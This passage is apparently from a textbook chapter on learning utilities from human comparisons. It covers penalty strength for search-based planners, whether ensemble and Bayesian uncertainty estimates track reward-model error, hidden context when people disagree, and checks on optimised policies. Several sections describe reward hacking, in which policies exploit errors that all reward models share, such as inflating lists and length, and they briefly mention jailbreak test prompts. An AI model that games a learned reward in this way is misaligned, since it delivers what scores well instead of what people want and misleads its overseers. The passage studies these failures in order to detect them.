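Even a penalty with the right form needs the right strength. Bakshi and Bose studied this with simulated robots that plan by search. At each step, the planner tries 256 variations on a plan from a policy trained to imitate demonstrations. It weights each variation by exp(predicted utility / temperature), carries out the first action of the weighted average, and plans again. These weights give the KL-optimal policy over the 256 plans, and a low temperature acts as a weak penalty.

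In one task, the robot had to open a drawer, and the utility was fitted to 300 human comparisons. The imitating policy opened the drawer every time, with a true return of 898. The planner opened it in all 20 runs at a high temperature, with a return of 851, but in none at a low temperature, where the return fell to 216. With the true utility, the planner's return at the low temperature was 1,090, so the search did not cause the failure. The fitted utility had predicted 97% of held-out answers correctly, so that test did not reveal the problem.

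Weak penalties don't always do harm. On a window-opening task, the planner did better at low temperatures, where the penalty is weak, for every number of comparisons tested. One fixed strength therefore can't suit every task, because the best strength depends on how well the utility ranks the plans the planner is choosing between.

Bakshi and Bose derive a rule for setting the strength of the penalty. If the errors σ are at least as large as the spread of predicted utilities across the plans, no choice guarantees an improvement, so the planner shouldn't search. Otherwise, it should use a chi-squared penalty and adjust the temperature until temperature × √χ² equals σ. They estimate σ by having someone rank 100 pairs of the planner's proposals and counting how often the fitted utility agrees with those rankings.

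With rankings based on the true return, this rule succeeded in every run of the drawer task and a plate-sliding task. With utilities fitted to 500 simulated answers, it kept 86–94% of the imitating policy's return. It was the safest correction tested, but not searching at all would have been better on these two tasks. On the window task, the rule was too cautious and lost some of the benefit of searching.

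The rule was less reliable when people did the ranking. When the researcher who had supplied the answers for the drawer utility also ranked the 100 pairs, the rule relied too heavily on the utility and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it hardly searched and opened the drawer in all 10.

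## Can the learner's estimate of its own uncertainty be trusted?

Bakshi and Bose's rule protected the robot only when their estimate of the utility's errors was high enough. Pessimism, optimism and posterior sampling also need an estimate of uncertainty that is large wherever the fitted utility is wrong. A posterior can't guarantee this, because it spreads probability only over the utilities that the model can represent. If none of them matches the person's, more comparisons make the learner more confident in a wrong answer.

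### Narrow and mistaken

The kitchen robot's features count moves and spills, but suppose the person also dislikes the noise of fast moves. Each move lowers utility by 1 as before, a spill lowers it by only 2, and the noise of a fast move lowers it by 1 more. The designer wants to learn how much spills matter, so every comparison shows a slow, clean crossing and a fast one with a single spill. The true utilities of the two crossings are −10 and −12, and the person picks the slow one 88% of the time.

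The learner has no feature for noise, so it explains these answers with a spill penalty w of 7. After 10,000 comparisons, the 95% interval for w runs from 6.94 to 7.06. Every value in that interval makes the robot move fast, with a predicted utility of about −8.5. The true expected utility of moving fast is −11, so the robot should move slowly. The interval is too narrow for pessimism to lower the predicted utility much, so pessimism wouldn't help. An ensemble wouldn't help either, because every member would learn a w near 7.

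A step utility can fail in the same way if, as before, the robot's state records only whether the last move spilled. Suppose noise is not a problem, but the person's utility falls by 8 units for the first spill and by 30 for each later one. If no compared crossing had more than one spill, the learner learns a penalty of 8 for every spill and scores moving fast at −9. The true expected utility of moving fast is about −11, because a robot that always moves fast spills at least twice in 8% of its crossings. If the state recorded the number of spills, the posterior could at least show that no comparison had tested a second spill.

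The noise model can also be wrong. Bradley–Terry treats mistakes as random, but people may repeat the same mistake. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) describes earlier work in which a model trained on 60,000 comparisons of summaries copied the opening sentences of each article. The researchers thought the labellers were short of time and preferred copied text because it was likely to be accurate. More answers from the same labellers would have narrowed the posterior without correcting the mistake. A posterior is also too narrow if the learner treats related answers as independent. Ten people with the same habit may provide only as much evidence as one of them, in which case the posterior's standard deviation is about a third of what it should be.

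Some wrong noise models do no harm. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied influences on people's answers that the model leaves out. If these influences are independent and have the same well-behaved distribution for every option, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited comparisons still ranks the options by average utility. A habit of favouring one kind of option, such as copied text, breaks this condition.

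Finally, some preferences don't fit any utility. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who judges a robot on three features and prefers whichever option is better on two of them. In the kitchen, this person might rank three crossings as follows.

| Crossing | Speed | Quietness | Dryness |
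|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

Suppose a person always prefers trajectory A to B, B to C, and C to A. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three trajectories the same utility and predicts that the person will choose at random, although they answer each comparison the same way every time. More comparisons only make the learner surer that the three are equally good. Colaço Carr and colleagues do not fit a utility, and instead look for a policy that no other policy beats on average. In this example, that policy picks each trajectory a third of the time.

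### Does disagreement track error?

Most tests of uncertainty estimates for language models have used ensembles. Gleave and Irving started every member from the same pre-trained model, gave each a new final layer and a different sample of the data, and fine-tuned them on comparisons of summaries. To know the true probability of each answer, they trained one model on the full data set and used its predictions in place of people's answers. They could then check whether the ensemble's members disagreed more on pairs where the ensemble's prediction was further from the true probability.

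Disagreement among ensemble members was only weakly correlated with error. The rank correlation was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with larger ensembles, and a correlation of 0.36 explains about 13% of the variation. When Gleave and Irving used disagreement to choose 4,096 comparisons to learn from, the resulting model was no more accurate than one trained on a random selection.

Yet the ensemble's averaged predictions were well calibrated against people's real answers, so summaries with a predicted 80% chance of winning won about 80% of the time. A learner can achieve this by correctly estimating how noisy people's answers are overall, without identifying which of its predictions are poor.

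A weak signal could still be useful if the ensemble members disagree about the particular responses that an optimiser would exploit. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this with five reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random seeds. They used a model with 7 billion parameters in place of the person, and in some experiments they flipped a quarter of its answers to imitate human disagreement. The policy optimised the average of the five scores, the lowest of them, or the average minus a multiple of their variance.

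In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, all three scores led to a higher final true score than a single reward model did, by about 30% with clean answers and about 75% with flipped ones. With flipped answers, the policy still over-optimised the average, but not the two cautious scores.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious scores reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. When the policy optimised the average of scores fitted to flipped answers, the variance between ensemble members rose about 2.5-fold during training, compared with about 20% under the variance penalty. So optimising the average had moved the policy towards responses that the members disagreed about.

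Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human comparisons in *Helping or Herding?* and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They also tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion that ensemble members are too alike because they share their pre-training. They pre-trained five language models from scratch, differing only in the random seed, and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

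On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest of these models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between them. But when two models with different pre-training each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. The accuracy tests therefore did not reveal large differences in what the models would lead a policy to do.

Eisenstein and colleagues first had to make the models' scores comparable, because each model shifts its scores for a given prompt by an arbitrary constant. They did this by adding a small penalty during training that pulled the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

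An ensemble of five reward models with different pre-training did better than an ensemble of five that differed only in fine-tuning. When each was used to choose the best of n sampled summaries, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than the starting model's 90% of the time for the ensemble with different pre-training, 87.3% for the one with different fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single reward model. The ensemble figures come from averaging the members' scores, which usually worked about as well as more cautious ways of combining them.

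But all members of the ensemble shared some errors. In the comparisons used to train a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained a list. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's responses did. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest stretch of text they shared with the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member rewarded these changes, so disagreement between members could not be used to detect them.

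For example, suppose each extra sentence raises utility by 0.2 among the compared summaries, and the members' estimates of this effect have a standard deviation of 0.02. For a summary with ten extra sentences, they predict a gain of 2 units with a standard deviation of only 0.2. If readers lose patience after three extra sentences, all the members are wrong, and subtracting a few standard deviations from the predicted gain wouldn't stop the policy from writing too much.

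The two 2023 studies are compatible. Coste and colleagues used a reward model in place of a person, and that model may extrapolate much as the ensemble does. They also flipped its answers at random, whereas people's errors can be biased in one direction. Ensembles can reduce errors that differ between members, but they can't detect errors that all members share.

### Newer Bayesian and probabilistic models

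Recent work has made uncertainty estimates easier to compute and compare. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), for example, applies the Laplace approximation to a trained reward model, but only to a final layer of about 512 weights. This requires little computation but, as in Bayesian REX, leaves out uncertainty about the features.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares this kind of Bayesian final layer with two types of ensemble and with a method that randomly switches off parts of one network. The models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters and learned from three sets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each. The main score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones. A prediction counts as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap.

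The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but an ensemble of small final networks beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback. Model size and the choice of starting model mattered most. Methods that keep the language model fixed did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model.

The predicted probabilities were reasonably calibrated on a separate benchmark, with average errors below 10 percentage points. The bounds on those probabilities had average errors below 1 point, but this measure counts only cases where the true frequency falls outside the bounds, so even uselessly wide bounds would score well. *RewardUQ* also doesn't train policies against any of these models, so it doesn't show whether the bounds hold for responses that an optimiser has selected.

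Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a model on numerical ratings of responses to predict an interval for each rating. They set aside a fifth of the training data and choose how wide to make the intervals so that about 90% of the set-aside ratings fall inside. This technique, called *conformal prediction*, guarantees the same coverage on average for new responses, provided they come from the same distribution as the set-aside data.

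Pan and colleagues then checked predictions on the half of the test responses with the narrowest intervals. Their model explained 54%, 79% and 98.5% of the variation in ratings on three data sets, compared with 53%, 77% and 95.5% for the best earlier methods. They also report less reward hacking in the abstract, but their experiments tested only predictions on fixed data. They acknowledge that the intervals may become unreliable when a designer needs them, because policy optimisation changes the distribution of responses.

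*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) reviews earlier probabilistic reward models that reduced over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling or improved the trained policy. These results suggest that uncertainty estimates can help optimisation, but a better policy doesn't prove that the estimated uncertainty was high wherever the learned utility was wrong. The ensembles in the list experiment, for example, improved the average result but missed the errors that all their members shared.

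Even a correct measure of disagreement can be imprecise. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that the variance of K normally distributed scores has a relative error of √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% for a five-member ensemble. Reducing this error to 10% would take 201 members.

### When people disagree with each other

So far the comparisons have come from one person, but large data sets combine answers from many people. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects an answer but isn't available to the utility model, such as who answered or what instructions they were following.

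In their example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and the company asks users whether they want to read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility by reading about it, while 20% have low incomes and gain 10 units. Mentioning the grant has an average utility of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2. But 80% of users answer that they don't want to read about it, so the best Bradley–Terry fit gives leaving it out a utility ln 4, or 1.39 units, higher than mentioning it. After 10,000 answers, the standard error of that difference is only 0.025, even though the difference is wrong for every student and mentioning the grant has the higher average utility.

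With more options, the fit ranks them by their average chance of beating the others, a voting rule called the *Borda count*. This rule counts how many people prefer an option but not how strongly they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the average utilities from such answers, however many there are. In the example, the answers would be the same if low-income students gained 2 units instead of 10, but leaving the grant out would then have the higher average utility.

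Their remedy, *distributional preference learning*, gives each option a range of utilities instead of a single number. In one version, option a has a normal distribution with mean μ(a) and standard deviation s(a), and the predicted probability that people choose a over b is

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)).

An option gets a large s if it wins about half its comparisons against both good and bad alternatives. This spread describes how much utilities vary with the hidden context, not the learner's uncertainty, though it is easily mistaken for a posterior. If 75 of 100 people prefer one response, the standard error of its estimated lead is 0.23 units. If 7,500 of 10,000 prefer it, the standard error falls to 0.023, but a quarter of the people still prefer the other response.

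Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on comparisons of chatbot responses. In half the data, people had picked the more helpful response, and in the other half the less harmful one, but the model couldn't see which instruction applied. To measure the effect, they calculated the share of the variation in utility that comes from differences between responses:

r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + average of s²).

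With the normal version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the conflict without any labels for it.

They also used the spread to make the model's rankings more cautious. The test prompts were *jailbreaks*, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary utility model trained on the combined data ranked the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of them. A distributional model that divided utility into a fixed set of levels did so for 32.1% when they ranked answers by average utility, but for 13.4% when they used the lowest hundredth of the distribution. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2% either way.

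Avoiding whatever people disagree about worked well here because one group of answers was about preventing harm. The grant is a harder case because the outcome depends on which option is used as the reference, as it does with other worst-case rules. If utility is measured relative to leaving the grant out, mentioning it has a utility of −1 for most students, so a pessimistic learner leaves it out. If utility is measured relative to mentioning the grant, leaving it out has a utility of −10 for low-income students, so the same learner mentions it.

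The distinction also matters for exploration, because a learner that asks about whatever has the largest spread may keep asking about a topic on which people disagree. The designer can find out which kind of spread it is by recording who answered and asking some people the same question again. Suppose a response wins 75% of the time. If each person picks it with a 75% chance, independently each time, the same person will give the same answer twice only 62.5% of the time. If people are consistent but disagree with each other, they will repeat their answers every time. Asking two different people doesn't help, because they agree 62.5% of the time in both cases.

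### Checking the policy that was chosen

Designers usually check calibration on *held-out comparisons*, which they collect with the rest but keep out of training. They group these comparisons by predicted probability and check how often the person gave the predicted answer in each group. This can reveal overfitting or a badly wrong noise scale. But held-out comparisons normally show the same kinds of behaviour as the training ones, so they don't test the learned utility on the behaviour that an optimiser finds.

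The noisy kitchen robot would pass this check perfectly. Its designer could find the mistake by asking the person to compare new crossings from the fast policy with slow, clean ones.

| Comparison | Learner's prediction | Person's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out: slow, clean crossing beats fast one with one spill | 88% | 88% |
| Fast, clean crossing beats slow, clean one | 99.3% | 50% |
| Random crossing by the fast policy beats slow, clean one | 63% | 34% |

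In the training data, every fast crossing was noisy and had a spill, so the spill penalty could also account for the noise. The fast policy is just as noisy, but 59% of its crossings have no spill, so the penalty doesn't account for the noise in those crossings. Bakshi and Bose's simulated drawer-opening robot failed in a similar way, even though its fitted utility had done well on held-out answers.

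The second row checks the utility's calibration on behaviour from the optimised policy, and the third checks whether the policy is an improvement. Fifty comparisons would usually be enough to tell 63% from 34%. Including trajectories from the reference policy is important because if every response from an optimised language model contains a list, comparing two of them can't show whether people want lists.

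The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends human judgements alongside calibration checks, adversarial prompts and safety tests. Another reward model is a weaker substitute for human judgement, especially if it was trained on the same comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when they judged their policies with a separate language model, not trained on those comparisons, than when they used their own larger reward model.

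A designer can check for some warning signs without collecting new answers. Comparing the length or format of responses before and after training would have caught the rise in lists from 8% to about half. Miao and colleagues use a more general check, which measures how far each response is from the reference policy's responses in their model's feature space. They fit a normal distribution to the reference policy's responses and flag any response so distant that the distribution would produce one at least as far away less than 1% of the time. If training changed nothing, they would expect to flag about 1% of responses, so a rising share can be a reason to stop training. But an unusual response may also be a good one, so people still need to review the flagged responses.

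A policy can win most fresh comparisons and still have a lower expected utility if it occasionally does something terrible. A hundred trajectories without a disaster are consistent with a disaster rate of about 3%. If the designer adds the fresh comparisons to the training data and optimises again, they are no longer an independent test. The new policy may exploit a different error, so it needs new comparisons.
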